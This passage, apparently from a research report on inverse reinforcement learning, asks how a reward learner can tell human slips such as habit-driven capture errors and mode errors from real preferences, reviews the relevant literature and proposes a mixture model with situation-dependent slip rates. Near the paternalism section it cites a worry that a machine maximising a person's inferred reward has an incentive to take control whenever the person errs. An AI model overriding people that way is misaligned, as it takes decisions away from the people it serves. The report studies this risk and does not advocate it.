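Here *D* measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the states the person visits. Improving the demonstrator model therefore lowers the limit on the reward error. The constant *c* comes from strong log-concavity, a condition that requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a certain amount as the reward parameters vary. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best.

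A capture error with a fixed slip rate violates the condition on curvature. Let *h* be the probability that habit takes over, and let *p* be the probability that the clerk would otherwise choose the old ledger. The overall probability of the old ledger is then

*h* + (1 − *h*)*p*.

As the new ledger becomes more valuable, *p* approaches zero, but the total never falls below *h*. Its logarithm therefore levels off, whereas the condition requires it to fall ever more steeply. If *h* is 4 per cent and *p* follows the Boltzmann formula, the condition fails whenever *p* is below about 17 per cent. For most steps *p* would be below that, since people seldom choose the wrong option deliberately. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, has the same effect. Such errors don't necessarily cause large mistakes about the reward, but Hong's bound doesn't rule those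 mistakes out.

Hong and colleagues found in experiments that the reward error fell smoothly as the demonstrator model improved. Most of the demonstrators were simulated people who were short-sighted, still learning the task, or acting on false beliefs about the effects of their actions. The false beliefs are the closest to mode errors, but they stayed constant, whereas a person may know the mode at one moment and lose track of it the next.

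Ten people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them and mixed its behaviour with that of a near-perfect pilot to produce a range of demonstrator models. The more a model resembled the real players, the more accurately the learner located the pad. This is encouraging evidence about a real, systematic error, but misjudging gravity is a mistake rather than a slip, and the learner had to infer only one number.

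Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, contest the optimistic reading, pointing out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical. They also object to measuring error by squared distance. If a reward function has very small values, reversing all its signs produces a function that is almost identical by that measure but ranks policies in the opposite order.

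They use a measure based on how reward functions rank policies to prove that no continuous demonstrator model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a small reward error, however small the change in behaviour. The guarantee fails when two options are nearly tied. A clerk who picks the new ledger 50.5 per cent of the time behaves almost exactly like one who picks it 49.5 per cent of the time, yet the learner draws opposite conclusions about which ledger they prefer.

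These results are compatible because Hong and colleagues exclude the cases that Skalse and Abate use to rule out a general guarantee. For slips, the practical question is how much more often the demonstrator takes the right action than any other. If the margin is wide in every state, a small change in the slip rates will not alter the best policy. But if a distraction such as a phone call brings the slip rate close to one half, a slightly longer call could alter it.

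### When a known error helps

Errors can also give the learner information if it knows how the person errs. Someone who never errs shows which of two options they prefer but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person errs more often when the options are close in value, so the frequency of their errors shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about which possible reward function is the true one, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

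They also compared eight kinds of irrationality with perfect rationality in 20 small simulated worlds. For seven of the eight, they found at least one strength of the bias at which a learner that modeled the bias correctly inferred the reward better than it could from a rational person. Many other settings made inference worse, so the results show only that errors can help.

In one driving simulation, for example, the learner had to tell which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

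The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than any difference between the biases. Part of the damage may have come from fixing β at 10 in this comparison, since Ghosal and colleagues later found that overestimating β is especially harmful.

Chan and colleagues studied biases in planning or random variation in choice, so their results only partly apply to slips. A short-sighted driver's errors are informative because they depend on what the driver wants. In a capture error, the habit produces the same action whatever the current goal, so a learner can't infer anything about the goal from that action. A learner that knew the slip rate could avoid being misled, but it would learn less from a clerk who sometimes slipped at that step than from one who never did.

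A mode error can reveal more about a person's goal than the correct action would, because the error still suits that goal in the mode the person believes is on. Suppose that saving and printing a document both begin with the Enter key in the actual mode, but with S and P respectively in another. A person who wrongly believes the other mode is on and presses P reveals that they want to print, whereas pressing Enter would have been consistent with either goal. To use this evidence, the learner would have to identify which mode the person had in mind.

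## Whether behaviour alone can separate a slip from a preference

A learner can infer something about a person's goals from their errors, but only if it has an accurate model of how the person errs. In practice, it usually has to infer both the goals and the error model from the same recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the learner has unlimited recordings and favours the simplest explanation.

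### Four explanations of one clerk

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by pairing a reward function *R* with a planner *p*, their name for the demonstrator model. The pair fits if *p*(*R*), the policy that the planner produces from the reward function, is the one the person follows. They assume that the learner already knows this policy perfectly, so more recordings would add nothing. Any reward function can still fit, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy.

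Suppose, for simplicity, that the clerk picks the old ledger whenever the phone rings and the new one otherwise. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

| What the clerk wants | How the clerk's wants lead to actions |
|---|---|
| The new ledger always | The clerk picks the ledger they want, except that the old routine takes over when the phone rings |
| The old ledger when the phone rings, otherwise the new one | The clerk always picks the ledger they want |
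| Nothing in particular | The clerk picks the old ledger when the phone rings and the new one otherwise, whatever they want |
| The new ledger when the phone rings, otherwise the old one | The clerk always picks the ledger they don't want |

The explanations that the clerk wants nothing, or always does the opposite of what they want, are absurd, but a learner can't rule them out just by preferring simple explanations. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's main result. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short instruction (apply the planner to the reward function) produces the policy from any explanation that fits. A few more instructions turn the policy into a trivial explanation, in which the person earns a point for whatever they actually do and always takes the action that earns a point. This trivial explanation is therefore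 almost as short as the shortest one that fits.

Favouring the simplest explanation of behaviour can't even distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the person's behaviour, so does the negated reward function paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

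For the same reason, simplicity does little to separate the clerk who slips from the clerk who opens the old ledger on purpose. An exception for ringing phones has to appear in either the planner or the reward function, and it takes up about the same space in both. If a single habit explains slips at many steps, the reward function doesn't need a separate exception for each step either, because it can give a point for every action that a person with that habit would take. Simplicity therefore favours a compact account of the clerk's behaviour without showing which part of that account describes what the clerk wants.

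Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the trivial ones. They say that a description of how people really err would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this claim. Both results require a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the true explanation had the shortest description.

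These results apply when the designer allows any planner, which no designer does. Assuming that people usually get what they want rules out the perverse clerk. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as wanting something or acting reasonably, and observation alone can't supply them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally. But assuming that people usually get what they want doesn't separate the slipping clerk from the deliberate one, because both clerks usually do. To separate them, the designer needs a more specific assumption, such as that a ringing phone rarely changes which ledger a firm wants.

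### Why better predictions don't help

In a 2015 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He gives the name "easy goal inference problem" to the task of using this table to work out what the person wants, and he considers it wide open.

Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person can only lead to perfect imitation. For a machine to do better than the person, an error model has to specify which parts of the person's behaviour to drop. He expects an error model to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but they can't train an error model this way because accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

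Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Posting an invoice is a very narrow task, yet a simple error model fails there if the clerk slips during most phone calls. So even on a narrow task, the errors must be of a kind that the simple model can represent.

Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can go wrong when its model of a person is misspecified. Suppose someone takes a drug widely known not to work. They may believe it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want the side effects. In this report's terms, these are a mistake, a slip and a preference, and a video of the person swallowing the pill would look the same in all three cases. Similarly, a learner that observes only keystrokes might infer that someone who keeps forgetting their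 passwords likes resetting them.

In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors elsewhere would give it a lower score than the first model. Rare slips can be misread for the same reason, because identifying their cause correctly improves a learner's prediction score very little.

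Adding the right kind of error to the model can at least prevent false certainty. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model with only random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the immediate future, never assigned this a high probability.

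If a learner's model allowed for a clerk who slips whenever the phone rings, the learner would be similarly uncertain. Suppose the designer initially thinks a slipping clerk is 100 times as likely as a deliberate one, and both explanations predict the recordings equally well. The odds will still be 100 to 1 after a million recordings. This is much better than growing more certain of a false preference, but the odds come entirely from the designer's initial assumption.

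### Discarding choices made in suspect conditions

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off, because they traditionally assume that people's choices reveal what they prefer. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep choice as the guide without assuming that every choice is a good one. They mention that American visitors to the UK are often injured or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that the traffic comes from the right. It would be absurd to infer from this that the visitors don't mind being hit. In this report's terms, their mistake looks like a capture error.

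Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the available options and what they call ancillary conditions. These conditions, such as the order in which a menu lists the options, may affect the choice but have no bearing on how good the options are. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the other when both are available. If the person's choices conflict, the method doesn't rank the two.

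The rule gives a more cautious reading of the clerk's choices than a random-noise model does. The clerk picks the new ledger on quiet days and usually the old one during calls, so neither is unambiguously chosen. Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict when slips are random, because one stray click on a quiet day would also be enough to leave neither ledger unambiguously chosen.

To reach firmer conclusions, Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices made in suspect conditions, where the person probably misunderstood the options or overlooked some of them. They define a mistake as a choice in suspect conditions that the person's other choices contradict, which covers both slips and what this report calls mistakes. If the seven recordings with a ringing phone are suspect, only 13 remain, and in all of them the clerk picks the new ledger.

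One objection is that somebody has to decide which conditions are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting the person decide which of their own choices should count. But that decision would also be made under particular conditions, and someone would have to judge whether those were suspect too, with no natural place to stop. They also consider keeping the choices that form a coherent pattern and ignoring isolated anomalies. But any behaviour is coherent if one looks at a small enough part of it, and the clerk's choices during phone calls are fairly coherent by themselves.

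Bernheim and Rangel mainly reply that evidence other than choices can settle many cases. Suppose someone chooses one way when they hear all the information aloud and another way when part of it is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the first choice. Evidence can also come from brain scans, tests of what the person knew, or the person's own statement that they overlooked something. Without hard evidence, Bernheim and Rangel would still provisionally treat a condition as suspect if reasonable people agree that it is. Anyone who disagrees can repeat the analysis with the choices made under that condition included and see what changes.

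This makes the judgement open to inspection, which is an advantage over hiding it in a formula. Someone still has to make the judgement, and the conclusion about the clerk depends on it, because excluding the seven recordings turns an unclear preference into a unanimous one. The interruption experiments give some independent reason to suspect those recordings, since they show that brief distractions increase errors. They can't show that this clerk was distracted rather than responding to the caller.

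Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether a condition is ancillary by asking whether it would change if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would not change, but a distraction belongs to the person choosing and would. A phone call has both aspects, because if a machine took over the ledger menu, the distraction would disappear but the caller's question would remain. We would therefore still need to know which of them had influenced the clerk.

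### Slips as hidden wishes

The argument so far depends on slips being poor evidence of what a person wants. Sigmund Freud held that slips reveal wishes people hide, sometimes even from themselves, and thought the meaning of some slips was unmistakable. If he was right, a learner that treats a repeated slip as a preference may have correctly inferred what the person wants.

Norman tests this view on his own slip of "reputation" for "representation", which he made while discussing another speaker's presentation. He admits that the slip is easy to explain in Freudian terms, as a sign that he was secretly concerned about the speaker's reputation. But a hidden concern could have caused the slip only when such a similar word fitted the sentence, so it can't be the whole explanation.

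Norman credits Freud with the idea that slips arise from competition between mental processes that run in parallel and mostly outside awareness, and he accepts that hidden motives may contribute to some slips. When someone said "You need a pencil to turn that slot" instead of "a coin", Norman's theory could explain how a wrong word got in but not why it was "pencil". He suggests that the speaker's other thoughts, or even a clinical analysis, might explain that. But he denies that we need to know a person's private thoughts to understand the mechanism.

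A Freudian could say that the clerk secretly misses the old ledger and that the phone merely lowers their guard. The recordings could hardly refute this, because a strong habit would produce the same clicks. Supporting it would require independent evidence of the wish, and evidence that clerks who miss the old ledger slip more often than equally practised clerks who don't. Having a wish also differs from wanting someone to act on it. Norman may well have been worried about the speaker's reputation, but he didn't want to announce it, and he took back the word as soon as he noticed it.

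### What other evidence assumes

If the recordings aren't enough to tell the two clerks apart, the designer can intervene or ask questions. Suppose the deliberate clerk opens the old ledger because callers ask about past invoices.

| What the designer does | Clerk who slips | Clerk who opens the old ledger on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the phone call with an equally distracting noise | Still often picks the old ledger | Picks the new ledger |
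| Moves the past invoices to the new ledger | Still often picks the old ledger during calls | Picks the new ledger |
| Asks straight afterwards which ledger the clerk meant to open | Names the new ledger | Names the old ledger |
| Makes the menu ignore clicks for a few seconds | Picks the old ledger less often during calls | Picks the old ledger as often as before during calls |

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds, because one can always write a reward function that fits the clerk's behaviour in all these situations. The interventions help only if the designer assumes something about what people want. A designer who replaces the call with a noise, for example, assumes that nobody wants a different ledger because of a noise. That seems safe, and much more so than the same assumption about a phone call, which can give the clerk a reason to act.

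Moving the past invoices removes the value of opening the old ledger, as in the devaluation experiments. The test assumes the designer has guessed the clerk's reason correctly. A clerk who opens the old ledger to look up a caller's address would keep opening it and appear to act from habit. The test also assumes the clerk knows about the move and remembers it. A clerk who chose the old ledger deliberately, without having heard about the move, would be making a mistake.

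Asking the clerk takes less effort, but it assumes that people know what they did and why. In one of Norman's examples, someone telling a story about a water skier nearly hit by another boat said "car" instead of "boat". When a listener pointed this out, the speaker doubted it until another listener confirmed it. Someone who asked only the speaker would have been told there was no slip. People's accounts of their own values also vary with small things like the order of the questions, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann don't think a learner can simply adopt them.

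A designer might instead ask how confident people were in each choice. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, many of them between a safe payment and a gamble. It compared three ways of detecting flawed choices: checking whether people understood the options, asking how confident they felt, and seeing whether the same pattern of choices appeared in similar tasks that had an objectively right answer. The similar tasks suggested that people's caution about small gambles was a flaw, but the confidence ratings suggested that the flaw was a lack of caution. The check on understanding did not identify either as a flaw.

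When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they weren't fully confident, many said only that the gamble might turn out badly or that they liked both options about equally. Their results concern gambles, but another reason not to rely on confidence to detect slips is that someone whose hand is following a familiar routine may feel no doubt at all.

Response times help identify some capture errors. Hardwick's participants made fewer habitual errors when they had more time to prepare, so a forced pause should reduce such errors. But deliberate choices also become fast with practice, so a quick click does not prove a slip. A pause would also do little for a clerk who is wrong about which ledger is open. Errors can be slow, too. When Bernheim and colleagues had people fill in tables describing the gambles, tables with errors took an average of 65 seconds, compared with 45 for correct ones.

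In principle, one could also examine the process that produced the action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think Bob is ahead because he is playing confidently. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether it relied on her cards or on Bob's manner, but only if we understood what each part of the procedure represented, which would be hard for a human brain. Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what happened in the pilot's mind beforehand, which a learner watching a video never sees.

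### Criteria for a slip, and some hard cases

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses a test that Bernheim proposed in 2016. Under this test, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. The test works well for mode errors but may miss capture errors, because a clerk can understand two ledgers and still click on the wrong one.

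A version suited to slips would have three conditions:

1. The person was pursuing a goal that called for a different action.
2. They knew which action that was, or would have realised if someone had prompted them to check.
3. They would have taken it but for something that they would not regard as a reason, such as a habit, a distraction or a resemblance between two buttons.

Requiring knowledge excludes mistakes. The clause about reasons separates the two clerks, since only the deliberate one would justify opening the old ledger by saying "because the phone rang". All three conditions concern the person's mind or what they would have done in other circumstances, so the recordings can provide evidence that the conditions hold but can't prove it.

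Someone who locks the front door every morning out of habit might lock it even when a housemate is following them out. A test that removes the value of the action would therefore correctly identify a habit. On ordinary mornings, however, they want the door locked, so locking it isn't a slip. A learner that discarded all habitual actions would lose a lot of good evidence about what people want.

The opposite problem arises when a person never notices a slip, so it is unsafe to assume that people intended whatever they left uncorrected. In one example from Norman's collection, a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror asked them to adjust the window, and repeated the request several times while the passenger grew increasingly confused. Norman suggests that people check their actions at several levels, and that the driver was checking only whether the word came out properly. Another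 person poured orange juice into a coffee cup instead of a glass, drank it, and noticed only when they wanted the cup for coffee. An uncorrected slip can still meet all three conditions, but the designer would have to detect it by comparing many occasions, because neither the person nor the recording would give any sign of it.

A slip can also be impossible to correct. One of Norman's informants, a smoker, had lost money in a cigarette machine and borrowed more to try again. He put 20 cents into the coffee machine by accident, and since he couldn't get the money back, he took the coffee, although he didn't really want it. He then fetched more change and bought cigarettes. Norman classes this as a data-driven slip.

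A learner watching the smoker would see him pay for coffee and collect it, just as someone who wanted coffee would. Paying was a slip, but taking the coffee was a sensible choice once he had paid. It shows at most that he preferred coffee to nothing, and doesn't show that he would have chosen to pay for it. His later trip for more change confirms that he wanted cigarettes, but he might have wanted coffee too, so we know that the payment was a slip only because he said so.

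### The charge of paternalism

When we call an action a slip, we claim that the person didn't really want what they chose. If a machine then does something else on their behalf, it overrules them for their own good, which critics call paternalism. The economist Robert Sugden objects that such claims assume a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts them. He sees no evidence for this agent. If a customer in a cafeteria picks whichever snack is at eye level, there may be no fact about which snack they truly prefer.

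Thoma accepts much of this but doesn't think it refutes Bernheim and Rangel's approach. People may have no complete ranking of snacks, yet they do want food that is cheap, tasty and healthy, and they can misjudge which snack best provides it. Correcting such an error helps them pursue their own ends. Bernheim and Rangel's method also leaves the choice open when those ends don't determine which snack is best.

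Sugden's objection is weaker for slips than for most of the behaviour he discusses. We don't need to assume a hidden rational self to explain the clerk's slip, because the clerk actually intended to use the new ledger a moment before the phone rang. But it is hard to know that they did. Thoma argues that anyone who wants to set aside a person's choice should bear a heavy burden of proof, and Bernheim and colleagues similarly consider it worse to condemn a sound choice than to miss a flawed one.

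Discarding a choice can have the same effect as overruling it. If a learner ignores the deliberate clerk's choices during calls, it is left with the 13 quiet recordings, which all favour the new ledger. Unless it treats calls as a separate, unresolved case, it will use the new ledger during calls too, and the clerk will have to search for past invoices while the caller waits.

Armstrong and Mindermann worry more generally that a machine that tries to maximise a person's inferred reward can always increase it by taking control whenever the person acts less than perfectly. The more errors the machine attributes to them, the stronger its incentive to intervene. Asking the clerk to confirm the choice of ledger would leave the decision with them. But a prompt that appeared every time would soon become routine, and the clerk might click Yes without thinking, like the person in Johnson's example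 who closed a document without saving an hour's work.

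## A demonstrator model with slip rates that depend on the situation

A learner can't tell from behaviour alone whether a repeated choice is a slip or a preference, but it can weigh the two explanations if its demonstrator model can represent both. The model must allow slips to be more frequent in some situations than in others and to lead to particular wrong actions.

This model combines known parts. Machine-learning researchers have mixed skilled and random actions, neuroscientists have fitted models with hidden states that last from one choice to the next, and computer scientists have inferred people's false beliefs about how controls work. No experiment described below tests the combination, so the case for it rests on evidence for the parts and on some arithmetic.

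### A mixture of four processes

At each step, the person either acts properly on their goal or makes a capture, mode or description error. Let *h* be the probability of a capture error and *d* the probability of a description error. If neither happens, let *u* be the probability that the person has the wrong mode in mind. The probability of an action *a* is then

P(*a*) = (1 − *h* − *d*) × [(1 − *u*) × G(*a*; *m*) + *u* × G(*a*; *b*)] + *h* × H(*a*) + *d* × D(*a*).

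G(*a*; *m*) is the probability that someone pursuing the goal would take action *a* in the device's actual mode, *m*. The designer can compute it with the Boltzmann-rational or epsilon-noise formula, so the model still includes ordinary random errors. G(*a*; *b*) is the same formula applied to the believed mode, *b*. H is the habit policy, which ignores the current goal, and D spreads its probability over actions that resemble the intended one. If *h*, *d* and *u* are all zero, only the random-noise model remains.

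*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) already uses a simpler mixture. It assumes that a person follows the best policy with a probability that depends on the person and the state, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. The learner estimates these probabilities and the best policy together. In one test, each of three simulated demonstrators had mastered one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The learner combined their strengths and scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

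That was the only one of four experiments in which letting expertise vary with the state helped. It did not improve results on recordings of people steering a robot arm or playing chess endgames. Varying expertise by state may therefore be useful only where people's reliability differs sharply between situations, as the clerk's does.

Beliaev and colleagues' mixture would also misread the clerk because, like the epsilon-noise model, it spreads errors evenly over the options. To represent a slip that happens more often than the right choice, a model has to concentrate errors on a particular option.

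### Slip rates and directions

Each slip rate is a logistic function of the situation:

rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature of the situation, such as whether a phone has just rung, and each *w* determines how much that feature matters. For a capture error, the features would include practice, interruptions and the time available to respond.

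At the ledger menu, a *w*₀ of −3.89 gives the clerk a capture rate of 2 per cent when nothing else is going on. If a ringing phone adds 5.28, the rate during calls is 80 per cent. If being in a hurry adds another 1, the rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent on a quiet day and from 80 to 92 per cent during a call. Several effects can therefore add together without pushing the rate past 100 per cent. The designer would use the multi-outcome version of this formula to keep *h* and *d* from adding up to more than one.

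A capture error follows the habit policy, which the designer can estimate from what the person used to do after the same steps. The mixture assumes that either the habit or the goal controls each action, but not both. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) instead models habit as a prior distribution over what the person intends, which the goal updates to a posterior. A mixture suits capture errors better, because Norman's driver followed his habit all the way home rather than ending up somewhere between his house and the fish store.

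For description errors, the designer scores each wrong option on its resemblance and closeness to the intended one, then makes each option's share of the errors proportional to exp(*v*₁ × resemblance + *v*₂ × closeness). With weights of 2 and 1, an identical button close by would be pressed by mistake about 20 times as often as a dissimilar switch at the far end of the panel.

### A believed mode that persists

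The model handles mode errors differently because a person who has lost track of the mode tends to stay wrong for several actions. It represents the mode the person believes is active as a hidden variable that carries over from one step to the next. One logistic function gives the probability of losing track, and another gives the probability of noticing the error.

Because a mode error persists until the person notices it, a run of wrong keystrokes is much more likely than it would be if the errors were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that someone loses track of the mode 5 per cent of the time after an interruption and has a 30 per cent chance of noticing after each wrong keystroke. The probability of three wrong keystrokes in a row is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 1 in 41. If they were independent errors, each with a probability of 5 per cent, it would be 1 in 8,000.

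The learner never sees which mode the person believes is active, but it can revise its estimate after every action. Suppose the probability of a wrong belief is 5 per cent before a keystroke. If someone with the wrong mode in mind would press that key 90 per cent of the time, and someone with the right mode in mind 1 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 83 per cent. The keystroke probabilities depend on the person's goal, so the learner has to repeat the calculation for each reward function it is considering.

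*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025) fits a model of this kind to hundreds of thousands of choices by 37 mice, which turned a wheel left or right to report where a pattern had appeared on a screen. In the model, a mouse is in one of several hidden states, each with its own logistic rule for choosing. The probability of switching states depends on the current state and on recent choices, patterns and rewards. This model predicted held-out choices better than one with fixed switching probabilities.

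Four states described the mice well. In two of them, the mice mostly followed the pattern, and in the other two they leaned strongly to the left or to the right. They typically stayed in a state for many choices in a row. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports similar one-sided states. For one mouse, a four-state model correctly predicted 78 per cent of choices, while a single-state model predicted 70 per cent.

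These studies show that a learner can recover persistent hidden states from choices alone, and that errors in some of those states have a consistent direction. But the states were ways of choosing rather than beliefs about a device. The experimenters also knew the right answer on every trial, whereas a reward learner has to work it out.

### Inferring what people think the controls do

The closest precedent for the mode part of the model is *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), in which Reddy, Dragan and Levine assume that a person's actions are nearly optimal for the way the person thinks the controls work, even if they are poor for the way the controls really work. Their method first finds the beliefs about the controls that make the person's actions most probable on tasks with known goals. It then uses these beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

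*Where Do You Think You're Going?* first tested this on simulated users who moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled buttons. One user had the same confusion everywhere; for instance, the button they took for "left" might always move them down. Another user's confusion varied from place to place, which is closer to a mode error. The method recovered the constant confusion much more easily. In both cases it became more accurate with data from a wider range of the user's goals.

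Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only with the constant confusion. A standard learner, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, inferred the wrong rewards. The same learner inferred accurate rewards when they gave it the user's beliefs, estimated beforehand. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together beat random behaviour but did much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

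Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. They played as if gravity were weaker than it was and often crashed. The beliefs that best explained their play corresponded to a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that worked out where each keypress would have taken the craft in that slower game, then chose the real action that came closest to that result. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in counterbalanced order. With the assistant, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

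Reddy and colleagues take this success as a sign that they had estimated the beliefs accurately, since nobody can check a real person's beliefs directly. But lower speed could also explain it, because the assistant cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. In addition, the experiment with people tested assistance, not reward inference.

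Misjudging gravity is a mistake, and Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs stay the same throughout. Modeling a mode error requires beliefs that change from moment to moment, which makes estimation harder. But a device has only a few modes, and its manual describes what the controls do in each, so the learner can choose from a short list of possible beliefs. Reddy and colleagues had to search a wide range of physics that a person might believe in.

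### Estimating slips and rewards together

If the designer doesn't know the slip rates, the learner can estimate them for each reward function it considers:

1. Start with a candidate reward function and a guess at the slip rates.
2. For every recorded action, calculate the probability that each of the four processes produced it.
3. Revise the slip rates to match. An action that was 70 per cent likely to be a capture error counts as seven-tenths of one.
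4. Repeat the previous two steps until the rates settle, then record how well this candidate explains the recordings.

Finally, the learner compares the candidates, taking their prior probabilities into account. Mohammadi and colleagues used this procedure, known as expectation maximization, to fit their mouse data. The procedure can settle on a poor answer if the initial guess is bad. Beliaev and colleagues, who fitted their mixture by a different method, dealt with the same problem in simulations by starting from 20 different points and keeping the best fit.

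For the calculation in step 2, suppose that the clerk wants the new ledger, that habit takes over in 80 per cent of calls, and that the clerk gets 2 per cent of deliberate choices wrong. If the clerk picks the old ledger during a call, the probability that habit caused the choice is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02), or 99.5 per cent, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the goal from that choice. Habit cannot produce a choice of the new ledger, so the learner gives that choice full weight as evidence.

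Reddy and colleagues' comparison showed that estimating everything together is not always wise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) infers a reward function along with how far ahead a person plans in each state. It describes joint inference of that kind as underexplored and splits its own method into two stages. Where the designer can measure slip rates on tasks with known goals, doing that first is safer.

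### The clerk's odds with a slip model

Under the random-noise model, the 20 recordings favoured the false explanation, that the clerk wants the old ledger when interrupted, by about 2.5 million to 1. Now suppose that a clerk who wants the new ledger slips in 80 per cent of calls, and that all other errors occur at a rate of 2 per cent.

Each of the six old-ledger choices has a probability of 0.98 if the clerk wanted the old ledger and 0.8 if the clerk wanted the new one and so slipped. Together they favour the false explanation by (0.98/0.8)⁶, or about 3.4 to 1. The one new-ledger choice has a probability of 0.02 if the clerk wanted the old ledger and 0.2 if the clerk wanted the new one, so it favours the true explanation by 10 to 1. The 13 quiet recordings are equally probable either way. The overall odds are therefore 10 to 3.4, or about 3 to 1, in favour of the true explanation.

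| What the learner assumes about a clerk who wants the new ledger | Odds in favour of the false explanation |
|---|---|
| Random noise with ε = 0.1 | 2.5 million to 1 |
| Slips in 30 per cent of calls | 35 to 1 |
| Slips in 60 per cent of calls | 0.95 to 1 |
| Slips in 80 per cent of calls | 0.34 to 1 |
| Any slip rate from 0 to 100 per cent, all equally likely | 0.99 to 1 |

Odds of 0.34 to 1 favour the true explanation by only about 3 to 1, so the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. A designer who started at 1,000 to 1 against the false explanation would end at about 3,000 to 1 against it. A designer who started with even odds, knowing that callers often ask about past invoices, would still be in real doubt, and rightly so, since the recordings fit both clerks almost equally well.

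Most of the limited evidence comes from a single click on the new ledger. If the clerk had picked the old ledger in all seven calls, the odds would have been about 4 to 1 in favour of the false explanation. The result also depends on how often a clerk who wants the old ledger would pick the new one by mistake. The calculation uses an ordinary error rate of 2 per cent, but in the full mixture, habit would usually lead this clerk to the old ledger as well. The clerk would then pick the new one in only 0.4 per cent of calls, and the odds would fall to about 0.07 to 1. If the ordinary errors are stray clicks, which habit does not prevent, the odds stay near 0.35 to 1.

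A rough slip rate is much better than none. Even if the model assumes 30 per cent, far below the clerk's true rate, the recordings favour the wrong conclusion by about 35 to 1, which a sceptical prior of 1,000 to 1 easily outweighs. But underestimating the rate only postpones the error. Another 20 recordings in the same proportions would raise the odds to about 1,200 to 1, enough to overcome that prior. For recordings like these, the assumed rate has to be above about 59 per cent for further data to favour the truth.

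### Why varying beta is not enough

A designer could keep the Boltzmann-rational model and let β vary with the situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) sets out the mathematics, though most of the planned experiments did not take place. Lerner points out that with only one demonstrator, β and the reward function are redundant because only their product affects the choices. Lerner therefore proposes recording several people who share a goal but are reliable in different situations.

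That would not help with the clerk. However low β is, the worse of two options never becomes the more likely one. If the clerk wants the new ledger, the best fit sets β to zero during calls, which makes each ledger equally likely and gives the seven interrupted choices a probability of 0.5⁷. If the clerk wants the old ledger, a suitable β gives that ledger a probability of 6/7 and fits the same choices about 7 times better. With twice as many recordings, the odds for this false explanation would be over 50 to 1.

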